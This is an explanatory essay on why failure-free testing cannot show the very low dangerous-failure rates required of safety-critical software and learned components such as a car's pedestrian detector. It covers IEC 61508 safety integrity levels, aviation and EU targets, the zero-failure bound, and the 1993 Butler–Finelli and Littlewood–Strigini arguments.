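# Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates for learned components

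## Failure-rate targets and where they come from

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples are the flight controls of an airliner, a railway signal, the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and the brakes of a driverless car. Regulators and standards bodies set limits on how often such a system may fail. Some limits allow one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation, others one in a billion. Checking a finished system against limits this low by running it and counting the failures takes too long to be useful, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

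Software engineers have known for decades that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, and two papers from 1993 set out the classic arguments. The problem has become pressing again with learned components, which are parts of a system, typically neural networks, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing out as rules. The amount of testing needed to support a claim about such a component depends on the failure rate claimed, and failure rates are expressed in several units that are easy to confuse.

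### Units and conversions

A dangerous failure is a wrong output or missing action that can lead to harm, such as a railway signal that shows green in front of an occupied track and could get people killed. Many errors are not dangerous. A signal stuck at red, for example, delays trains. The failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation, so a rate of 10^-7 per hour means one failure in ten million hours on average.

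It may seem odd to give software a rate at all. Software does not wear out, and a program that gets the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, answer that the randomness comes from the program's surroundings. Inputs arrive in an unpredictable sequence, a few of them trigger a fault, and from outside the failures look random. Suppose each input has the same small chance p of triggering a failure and the system handles K inputs an hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then

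1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

and the failure rate is simply K × p. Flight-control software that takes in new data ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour. To keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight down to 10^-9, p has to be about 2.8 × 10^-15. The sum assumes that p stays constant; if it drifts over time, the estimation gets harder still.

Hourly rates suit systems that operate continuously. A protective function that sits idle until something goes wrong needs a different measure, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor is the standard example. Multiplying this probability by the frequency of demands gives a rate. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a function that fails on 0.005 of demands and faces one demand a year, so it fails to stop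 the hazard once in 200 years on average. That is about 5.7 × 10^-7 failures per hour.

Road safety statistics usually count events per mile. The research organisation RAND reports 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. At an assumed average speed of 25 miles per hour, 100 million miles take four million hours, so the rate is about 2.7 × 10^-7 deaths per hour. At 50 miles per hour, it would be 5.5 × 10^-7. A slower fleet therefore looks safer per hour than a faster one with the same death rate per mile.

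The right unit for a failure rate depends on when dangerous failures are most likely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight-control electronics are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. Most targets are still hourly. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10^-7 per hour and "moderate" for rates between 10^-3 and 10^-7. From here on, "ultra-high reliability" also means a failure rate below 10^-7 per hour.

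### Safety integrity levels

Much of industry takes its targets from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems first published in 1998. Process plants, machinery, railways and cars have their own standards that build on it or relate to it. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, an idea that Bishop, in *SILs and Software*, traces to earlier guidelines from the British Health and Safety Executive. Each of the four levels has a band of permitted failure probabilities for functions called on less than once a year, and a band of hourly failure rates for functions that are called on more often or run continuously. The last column below gives the average time between dangerous failures at the upper end of each hourly band.

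| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

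On Butler and Finelli's definition, every function that runs continuously at SIL 3 or SIL 4 needs ultra-high reliability.

Analysts set the level for a given function through a risk analysis. They list the hazardous events, estimate how often each would happen without the safety function, and compare that with the frequency the owner or the authorities will accept. The function must reduce the first frequency to the second. If a dangerous overpressure would occur once a year and the plant can accept one in 200 years, the shutdown function must cut the frequency by a factor of 200, which means a probability of failure on demand of 0.005. That falls in the SIL 2 band. Lundteigen reports that some industries refuse to use SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run anything at that level. Railway signalling uses it widely because a railway has few other systems that could help reduce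 the risk.

Besides a target failure rate, a SIL sets rules on hardware layout, software development, procedures and tools, and these get stricter as the level rises. According to Lundteigen, one reason to keep the levels alongside the calculated probabilities is that the calculations leave out some types of failure and rest on uncertain data. So a product can be certified to SIL 3 on the basis of hardware calculations and a disciplined development process, without anyone having observed it for the ten million hours that the figure suggests. People dispute whether SIL figures apply to software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues that software failure rates rest on unwarranted assumptions, and *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) defends them.

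### Aircraft and trains

The most often quoted target is for civil airliners, where each catastrophic failure condition must occur at a rate below 10^-9 per flight hour. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft's systems that has a particular effect on the flight, such as the loss of all flight controls, and it is catastrophic if it can bring the aircraft down.

The target of 10^-9 per flight hour is derived from past accident rates. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so the allowance for all systems together is 10^-7 per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them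 gives each one 10^-9 per hour. Because the 100 is a round number, 10^-9 is not a precise measurement.

In the United States the 10^-9 figure appears in guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The current version, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), replaced a 1988 circular and relates the permitted probability of a failure condition to its severity. It describes one acceptable way to comply with the underlying regulation, and a manufacturer may propose another. When Littlewood and Strigini cited the 10^-9 requirement in 1993, they noted that it excluded software faults. Aviation deals with those faults mainly through rules on how developers write and check the code.

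A limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, or one per billion hours, is about what a passenger would want when the whole fleet is considered. The same two researchers calculate that, at this rate, the chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. Their figure implies about 100 million flight hours for the fleet, or some nine hours a day for each aircraft. It covers only one critical system, and an aircraft carries many. At 10^-7 per hour, the same fleet should expect ten such failures from that one system.

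Littlewood and Strigini cite a safety-critical processor for urban trains that had to have a failure probability below 10^-12 per hour, a thousand times stricter than the lower bound of the SIL 4 range. One of the key computer systems in an American air traffic control project instead had a limit on total unavailability, which had to be less than 10^-7, or three seconds a year.

### Road vehicles

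The closest thing to an official target for driverless vehicles in Europe is an indicative value of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation. It appears in a footnote to point 7.1.1 of Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles and leaves manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. The value was derived from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change the footnote.

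*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the European Commission's own research centre, describes the regulation's numerical target as only one example of how to use accident data. Manufacturers may instead use deaths per kilometre or per trip, or count injuries or collisions. The binding requirement is that the vehicle be free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle presents in comparable service. The target is therefore a benchmark based on the rate for the people or existing system that the new system would replace. Such benchmarks can also be lenient. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where humans are known to be quite prone to failure and a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

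The European value is a little over a third of the American 2.7 × 10^-7. The roads, speeds and mix of vehicles all differ, so this does not mean that Europe wants driverless cars to be nearly three times as safe as human drivers. Both figures also count deaths rather than dangerous failures. One crash can kill several people, and a dangerous failure can occur without a crash if the other party gets out of the way.

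### A pedestrian detector

A driverless car might use a neural network to detect people in camera images and brake when the network reports a pedestrian in the car's path. The network is the learned component. The European Commission requires an automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h.

Missing the pedestrian in one image is an error, but usually not a dangerous failure, because at ten images a second and 60 km/h the car travels only about 1.7 metres before the network processes the next image. The failure becomes dangerous when the misses continue until the car can no longer brake in time. Some false alarms also count as dangerous failures, since braking hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind can lead to harm.

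A failure-rate target for the network depends on the target for the car and a series of assumptions linking the two. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

- The whole car may cause 10^-7 deaths per hour, and the designers give the detector a tenth of that allowance, 10^-8.
- One missed pedestrian in ten dies. The detector may then have 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour.
- Once in 100 hours of driving, someone steps out in such a way that only the brakes can prevent a collision. The detector may miss one such person in 100,000, a probability of failure on demand of 10^-5.
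- The network processes 36,000 images an hour. Its allowance is one dangerous failure in about 360 billion images.

The last three lines describe the same performance in different units. One miss in 100,000 sounds like a strict but ordinary engineering requirement, while one failure in 360 billion images sounds hopeless, so it is worth asking for the unit when someone quotes a reliability figure for a neural network. Under IEC 61508, the hourly column would apply because the demands come more often than once a year, and 10^-7 per hour is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A faster car would need a better detector if nine in ten pedestrians survive only because the car is slow.

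### Setting, achieving and demonstrating a target

A phrase such as "a 10^-9 system" can mean that someone requires that failure rate, that the system achieves it, or that someone has shown that it does. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish these three meanings. Setting a target requires a risk analysis and a decision about what people will tolerate. Achieving it depends on how the system is designed and built, regardless of what anyone believes about the result. Demonstrating it, which they call "validating", means gaining justified confidence that the system meets the target.

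In their 2022 letter, Littlewood and Strigini accept that some critical aircraft systems have an extraordinarily impressive record over many years and may well have achieved ultra-high reliability. But the evidence came from massive use after the systems entered service, and nobody could have justified the same confidence beforehand. Even the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying for 30 years, accumulates only a tenth of the billion hours in which one failure is expected at the target rate.

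Testing can demonstrate less demanding targets. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target. The target could be this modest because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system.

The pedestrian detector falls between these cases, much closer to the airliner. A carmaker can easily specify a target of 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, and the network might meet it at release. But the carmaker needs evidence to know that it does, and the simplest evidence is a long test without a dangerous failure.

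## What failure-free testing can prove

Suppose the carmaker runs its pedestrian detector for T hours and records no dangerous failure. The failure rate could still be above zero, because even a poor system can get through a short test by luck. But the carmaker can calculate how likely a system with a given failure rate would be to run for T hours without a dangerous failure, and rule out the rates that make this very unlikely.

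### The zero-failure bound

Call the failure rate r and assume that it stays constant. With r in place of K × p, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − e^(−rT), so the chance of getting through the whole test without a failure is

e^(−rT)

A detector that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-hour test without failing. For a detector that fails once in 100 hours, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. So 1,000 failure-free hours are strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 100 hours, but hardly any evidence against a rate of one in 1,000.

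The tester has to draw a line somewhere, and the confidence level C sets its position. At 95% confidence, the line is the rate at which a clean test would happen 5% of the time, and the tester rules out everything above it. In general:

e^(−rT) = 1 − C

T = −ln(1 − C) / r

Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996 and −ln(0.01) is 4.605, T is about 3/r at 95% confidence, 4.6/r at 99%, and 0.69/r at 50%. Conversely, after T hours without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/T. This is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with a failure-free test at the stated confidence. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it is 0.003 per hour, or one failure in 333 hours.

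The table gives the failure-free time that each claim needs.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 per hour | 69,000 hours (8 years) | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| 10^-6 per hour | 690,000 hours (79 years) | 3 million hours (342 years) | 4.6 million hours (526 years) |
| 10^-7 per hour | 6.9 million hours (790 years) | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
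| 10^-8 per hour | 69 million hours (7,900 years) | 300 million hours (34,200 years) | 460 million hours (52,600 years) |
| 10^-9 per hour | 690 million hours (79,000 years) | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (526,000 years) |

Showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets its target of 10^-7 requires 30 million hours of failure-free testing, or 34 years with a hundred cars driving day and night. Raising the confidence to 99% makes the test about 50% longer, while each step down the table to a stricter target makes it ten times as long. Settling for 50% confidence does not help much, and a system exactly at the limit would then pass the test half the time.

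For a protective function, the tester counts demands instead of hours. If the function fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

which is again about 3/p at 95%. The Sizewell B limit of one failure in a thousand demands takes 2,995 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. The detector may miss one person in 100,000, so it needs about 300,000 emergencies without a miss. On the assumption of one emergency per 100 hours of driving, collecting them takes 30 million hours, the same as before.

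Measuring reliability per demand makes testing much more practical when a computer can generate the demands and check the answers quickly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran a control algorithm already in service through 320 test cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, one core can complete in about four hours the 4.61 million passes needed to claim a failure probability of 10^-6 per demand at 99% confidence. For real-time software, the equivalent claim is a failure rate of 10^-6 per hour, which needs 4.61 million hours of failure-free testing. Ashmore thinks this stretches plausibility.

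IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic in Annex D of Part 7, which lists how much failure-free history existing software needs to qualify for each safety integrity level. In the version that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, SIL 4 for continuous operation requires 3 × 10^9 hours at 95% confidence. That is enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, the strict end of the SIL 4 band. Ladkin and Littlewood found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, so they wrote their own guidance, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015). It lists the hours by failure rate instead, with 3 × 10^8 hours for 10^-8 per hour, the upper limit of SIL 4. Anyone quoting the hours for SIL 4 should therefore say which end of the band they mean.

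### Tests in which something fails

One failure does not make a test worthless, but it makes the test longer. If the tester allows up to k failures, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would happen with probability 1 − C. Writing m for rT, the expected number of failures, the condition is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 1 − C

When k = 0, this is the earlier formula. For larger k, finding m requires a computer or a statistical table. At 95% confidence, the factor of 3.0 rises to 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three.

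| Failures during the test | Hours to demonstrate 10^-7 at 95% | Hours to demonstrate 10^-7 at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 | 47 million | 66 million |
| 2 | 63 million | 84 million |
| 3 | 78 million | 100 million |

The tester must choose the permitted number of failures beforehand. Suppose a carmaker plans for 30 million failure-free hours, has one failure, and then extends the test to 47 million hours, hoping for no more. A detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

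The figures also apply only if the engineers leave the fault in place. In practice they will want to fix it, which creates a new system with no test hours. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each fault repaired. At the end, neither has any known defects. But only the first program's record gives reason to expect another 10,000 hours without failure, since the repaired program probably has more undiscovered faults.

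### Good systems that fail the test

A system can meet its target and still be unlikely to pass. The test length was set so that a detector with a true failure rate of exactly 10^-7 per hour has only a 5% chance of getting through 30 million hours, the equivalent of 3,400 years of driving, without a failure. A detector ten times better than the target has a 74% chance of passing. For a 95% chance, it would have to be about 58 times better than the target.

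Longer tests that allow a few failures are less likely to reject good systems. The table compares two tests of the 10^-7 target, both at 95% confidence.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 30 million hours | Chance of at most three failures in 78 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 per hour | 5% | 5% |
| 5 × 10^-8 per hour | 22% | 46% |
| 2 × 10^-8 per hour | 55% | 93% |
| 10^-8 per hour | 74% | 99% |
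| 10^-9 per hour | 97% | over 99.9% |

In the appendix to their 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli calculate how much testing is needed to tell a system that fails once in 10 billion hours from one that fails once in a billion, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and roughly a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. The tester runs many copies at once until the third failure, and rejects the system if that failure comes before the copies have run for a combined 8.2 billion hours. With 10,000 copies, a good system takes 342 years on average to reach its third failure. The tester could stop earlier and accept the system once the 8.2 billion hours had passed with fewer than three failures, but even that takes 93 years. If the tester waits only for the first failure and keeps the 5% risk of rejecting a good system, the chance of accepting the bad one rises above 50%.

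### The odds of another clean run

95% confidence means that if many testers repeated the whole test, the bounds they calculated would hold at least 95% of the time. This is different from the probability that this particular detector meets its target. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a view of which failure rates were likely before the test. Methods that use a prior are called Bayesian.

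Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about, which is the system getting through its next period of use. They look for a prior that represents complete ignorance and choose one that gives all failure rates equal weight. After t0 hours without a failure, each rate r keeps a weight proportional to e^(−r × t0), the chance that it would have produced the clean run. High rates lose nearly all their weight. The chance of surviving a further t hours at a known rate is e^(−rt), and averaging this over the reweighted rates gives

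chance of no failure in the next t hours = t0 / (t0 + t)

When t equals t0, the probability is one half, so after any failure-free run the system has an even chance of completing another of the same length. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours has a 99% chance of surviving a ten-hour flight, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer who starts from ignorance must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before believing that the system is as likely as not to run for another billion.

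With this prior, the probability that the failure rate is below r is 1 − e^(−r × t0), so the 95% limit is again 3/t0. In this special case, "95% confidence" does mean a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit. Ladkin and Littlewood read it this way when they describe 95% as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the condition.

Giving every rate equal weight is an odd way to represent ignorance, though, because it makes a rate between 10 and 11 failures an hour as likely beforehand as a rate between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this is rather unrealistic. A more common choice weights each rate in inverse proportion to its size, but after a failure-free test the resulting probabilities add up to infinity and are useless. Littlewood and Strigini argue that these details matter little, because the classical and Bayesian answers generally agree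 to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with extremely strong prior beliefs, which would need evidence of their own.

### Assumptions behind the figures

The zero-failure bound depends on five assumptions.

- The test follows the operational profile, meaning that inputs and situations occur as often in the test as they do in real use.
- Someone notices every dangerous failure.
- The failure rate is constant, during the test and afterwards.
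- The system does not change.
- Trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the chance of failure in the next.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a toy example to show how much measured accuracy depends on the operational profile. A network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another shows it 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both measurements are correct, but a German customer would get neither figure. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%.

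Differences between past and new use that are too small to notice in a sample can invalidate a claimed failure rate of 10^-7 per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that stops doing its job when a certain combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The combination never appears in the operating history because the record-keepers did not count maintenance as operation. In a new application, it occasionally occurs, and the software fails each time. If that happens once in a million hours, the failure rate is at least 10^-6 per hour, however many failure-free hours the records contain.

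They conclude that the test and the future use must have identical, not just similar, input distributions. Hardly any complex system could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. Ashmore is less strict, arguing that an estimate within a factor of ten is still useful for deciding which part of a system to improve, and that a tester who is unsure of the input distribution can repeat the test with several plausible ones. Repeating the test is practical for a claim of 10^-3, which takes relatively little testing, but at 10^-7 even one test would take more testing than anyone could do.

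Some inputs are unknown even to the manufacturer. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, retells how a ship's radar stopped working in the North Sea while experimenters jammed the satellite navigation signals. The manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, and only the suppliers of its parts could explain that one small component took its timing from GPS. Years of failure-free operation with good reception would have provided no evidence about that failure.

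If testers notice only half of the dangerous failures, a test with no recorded failures supports a bound of 6/T instead of 3/T. If they notice one in ten, it supports 30/T. For example, a pedestrian whom the detector overlooks may jump back onto the kerb without anyone in the car noticing. Even with a complete recording, somebody has to decide whether each output was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this checking can take much longer than running the software.

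A constant failure rate means that a system's chance of failing in the next hour does not depend on how long it has already run. If the mean time to failure is 10,000 hours at the start, it is still 10,000 hours after a year without failure. That year gives the observer evidence about the rate, but it does not make the system safer. Software that accumulates data as it runs can violate this assumption, and it can also violate independence if data from one trial is still in memory during the next. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that memory does not always rule out the method. A controller that reacts to a rapid rise in temperature has to remember earlier readings, but an analyst can treat the whole series of readings as a single input and the controller's response as a single trial. For the pedestrian detector, a reasonable trial is one person stepping into the road rather than one image, because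 images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

They also describe a typical client who wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 10^8 failure-free hours, more than three times as many as are needed to show a failure rate below 10^-7 per hour at 95% confidence. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on every input since start-up, including the order and timing. The same sequence is unlikely to occur twice, so the client cannot show that future sequences will follow the same distribution, and therefore cannot use the formula. Linux adds another difficulty, because it deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, and traces of one run can carry over into the next.

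### The objection that software is deterministic

Some engineers reject the calculation because software, unlike hardware, neither wears out nor varies from one copy to the next. Daniels and Tudor say that when a mechanical engineer asks for the reliability of a program, the answer is either 1 or 0. The standards also disagree. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evaluation of software, while DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, does not let developers derive failure rates from its software levels.

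Daniels and Tudor support the objection with examples. In one, a program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and the counter's maximum value is 65,535. The program works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail the next time. In another, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it runs faultlessly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin and Littlewood give a formal version of Butler and Finelli's reply that the randomness lies in the inputs. A deterministic program without memory is either always right or always wrong on a given input. If inputs arrive at random, each with a fixed probability, then whether the program fails is also random, and its probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, add that a deterministic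 program can still be unpredictable. A pseudo-random number generator returns the same output whenever it starts from the same value, but it is designed so that nobody can tell in practice what the output will be without running it.

One way to avoid statistics when testing a deterministic component is to try every possible input. Ashmore calculates that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, which have about 134 million combinations. The number of possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 24,000 digits, so a pedestrian detector can only be tested on a sample of its inputs.

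Ladkin replies that the counter carries over from one run to the next, so the runs are not independent trials, and that any competent tester would reset the program's memory before each run. In the leap-year example, the date is an input. The test used only dates earlier than those the program will meet in future use, so it never sampled the operational profile, and Ladkin sees no basis for the "high degree of confidence" that Daniels and Tudor attribute to the observer.

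When failures follow a schedule, the zero-failure bound can be right about the long-run failure rate but does not predict when the next failure will come. After 35,040 hours without a failure, the bound at 95% confidence is 8.5 × 10^-5 per hour, or one failure in about 11,700 hours. A program that fails every 29 February fails about once in 35,000 hours, which is within that bound. The counter program fails once in 65,536 runs, which is also within its bound of about one in 22,000.

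The leap-year fault can make the bound far too low when the test hours come from many copies running at once. A thousand copies running from March 2016 to February 2020 would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours, enough for a bound of 8.5 × 10^-8 per hour at 95% confidence. Then all thousand would fail on the same day, and the true rate would turn out to be over 300 times the bound. Daniels and Tudor make a related objection, denying that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin replies that the two are the same in every respect that matters. He is right if the trigger for a failure varies from copy to copy, as the behaviour of pedestrians does, but not if all copies share it, as they would a date, a map update or a satellite outage. Shared triggers matter because any test long enough to be informative about rates near 10^-7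 per hour has to use many copies.

The objection identifies conditions that people often ignore when they look up a number in Annex D, but it does not refute the method. Ladkin agrees that nobody should use the table that way, and Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumptions may hold for a simple interlock with no memory. They still disagree about the many systems in between. Daniels and Tudor would rely on mathematical proof and strict development rules wherever possible. Ladkin mentions a company whose industrial sensors have run for decades without a software failure but predate IEC 61508. Following the standard to the letter would mean replacing their proven software with new code, and the company would need statistics to use its operating record as an argument for the existing software.

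The dispute makes little difference for ultra-high reliability. Daniels and Tudor conclude that statistical models cannot in general demonstrate it, because the models' assumptions fail. Littlewood and Strigini accepted the assumptions in 1993 and still reached the same conclusion, because the testing would take too many hours.

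## The 1993 arguments that testing cannot reach the targets

At 95% confidence, the pedestrian detector needs 30 million failure-free hours to support a claim of 10^-7 failures per hour, and an airliner's flight controls need 3 billion to support a claim of 10^-9. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that no known method could justify such claims with a practical amount of testing, as did Littlewood and Strigini the same year. Their argument has four premises.

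1. The target is ultra-high, meaning fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.
2. A test supports a claim only in proportion to its length. A target ten times stricter takes ten times as many failure-free hours.
3. Nobody can test for long enough before release, even by running many copies at once or by modelling how the software improves as engineers repair it.
4. No other evidence makes up the difference, whether it is the developer's record, a mathematical proof or the use of redundant versions.
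5. Therefore nobody can demonstrate, before the system enters service, that it meets the target.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. The need for an ultra-high target comes from a risk analysis, and a designer can sometimes remove that need by giving the component a less critical job. The link between test length and the failure rate that can be claimed follows from the formula for the zero-failure bound. Most of the calculations in the two papers concern how much testing is feasible. The premise about other evidence is the easiest to challenge because it has to hold for every kind of evidence, including kinds nobody had thought of in 1993.

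### Life testing

Life testing means running copies of the finished system under real operating conditions and recording when they fail, without examining how they work inside. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10^-9. If its failure rate is constant, its mean time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9) ≈ 10^10 hours

When n copies run at once and a new copy replaces each one that fails, the expected time until the r-th failure is 10^10 × r / n. The table gives this time for the first failure (r = 1).

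| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^10 hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 10^9 hours (114,000 years) |
| 100 | 10^8 hours (11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 10^6 hours (114 years) |

Stopping at the first failure is quick but unreliable, so the test described earlier runs until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Expressed per input, this is the limit of 2.78 × 10^-15 from the earlier flight-control example, or one failure in 360 trillion inputs.

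Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. This holds for flight-control computers but not necessarily for cars. Their example target is also very strict, since 10^-9 per ten-hour flight is 10^-10 per hour, a tenth of the usual airliner limit. At the detector's target of 10^-7 per hour, 10,000 copies would have their first failure after about 1,000 hours on average, or six weeks. A carmaker with 10,000 test cars could therefore collect 30 million hours in about four months of driving day and night. It would have to pay for the cars and their supervisors, expose the public to an unproven system, and leave the software unchanged throughout. The case against life testing is therefore overwhelming for aircraft, but for cars it depends on what a company can afford and what the public will accept.

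### Reliability growth models

Developers normally start testing a program before it is finished. They run it until it fails, fix the fault and run it again, and the failure-free periods tend to get longer. A reliability growth model fits a statistical curve to these periods to estimate the current version's failure rate and predict how further repairs will change it. This is attractive because all the hours spent debugging count as evidence, whereas the zero-failure bound uses only the hours since the last change.

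These models can work well for modest targets. No single model is accurate for every program, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that developers can apply several to the same failure data and learn which to trust by comparing their predictions with what happens next. The test inputs still have to follow the operational profile.

Butler and Finelli used data from a Boeing experiment to check whether the models could demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In that experiment, described in *Software reliability* (1982), Nagel and Skrivan ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate the failure rate of each error. The times between failures were almost exponentially distributed, as expected if the failure rate is constant between repairs. Failure rates varied widely from error to error, which Nagel and Skrivan said invalidated many of the popular models of the time. They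 also found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly as they corrected more errors.

For one program, A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six successive stages of debugging. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415 × i

Here i is the number of the bug and p is the probability that an input triggers a failure at that stage. Each repair divides p by e^1.415, or about 4.1. The line first drops below 2.78 × 10^-15 at the 24th bug, so the developers must remove 23 bugs before the model predicts an acceptable program. The 23rd bug has a probability of 9.38 × 10^-15 per input, so finding it takes 107 trillion inputs on average. At a tenth of a second per input, testing for this bug alone would take 340,000 years.

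The other five programs in the experiment give similar results. The improvement per repair in the table follows from the slope of each fitted line.

| Program | Improvement per repair | Bugs to remove | Time to find the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.1 times | 23 | 340,000 years |
| B1 | 3.8 times | 25 | 330,000 years |
| A2 | 7.4 times | 17 | 150,000 years |
| B2 | 37 times | 9 | 45,000 years |
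| A3 | 1.7 times | 58 | 680,000 years |
| B3 | 3.7 times | 25 | 530,000 years |

Life testing of a single copy takes 1.14 million years to reach one expected failure. The growth model shortens this wait by a factor of between 1.7 and 25. It cannot do much better, because just before the last repair needed to reach the target, the program fails only a few times as often as the target allows. Waiting for that failure takes almost as long as waiting for the finished program to fail. For the wait to be only a year, that one repair would have to make the program over a million times more reliable.

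The 340,000-year figure is not a reliable forecast, because the line for A1 is based on six points that span three orders of magnitude, and Butler and Finelli extend it by another eleven. They assume the line fits perfectly over the whole range, which favours the growth model, but they see little reason to believe a model that is accurate at moderate reliability stays accurate at ultra-high reliability. Developers can also find bugs faster by reading the code or analysing it with software tools, but a bug found this way has no failure time, so the growth model cannot use it.

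### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the test records of a military-style command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure after every tenth failure from the 40th to the 130th. Littlewood (2000) reprinted the results in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* and gave the unit as seconds.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
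|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 seconds (1.8 hours) | 289 seconds |
| 70 | 16,186 seconds (4.5 hours) | 438 seconds |
| 100 | 42,015 seconds (11.7 hours) | 776 seconds |
| 130 | 74,364 seconds (20.7 hours) | 1,054 seconds |

Total test time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. After 130 repairs, the program still failed about every 18 minutes. The mean time to failure grew roughly as the square root of the test time. If that trend continued, reaching a mean time to failure of ten million hours would take more than a hundred billion years of testing.

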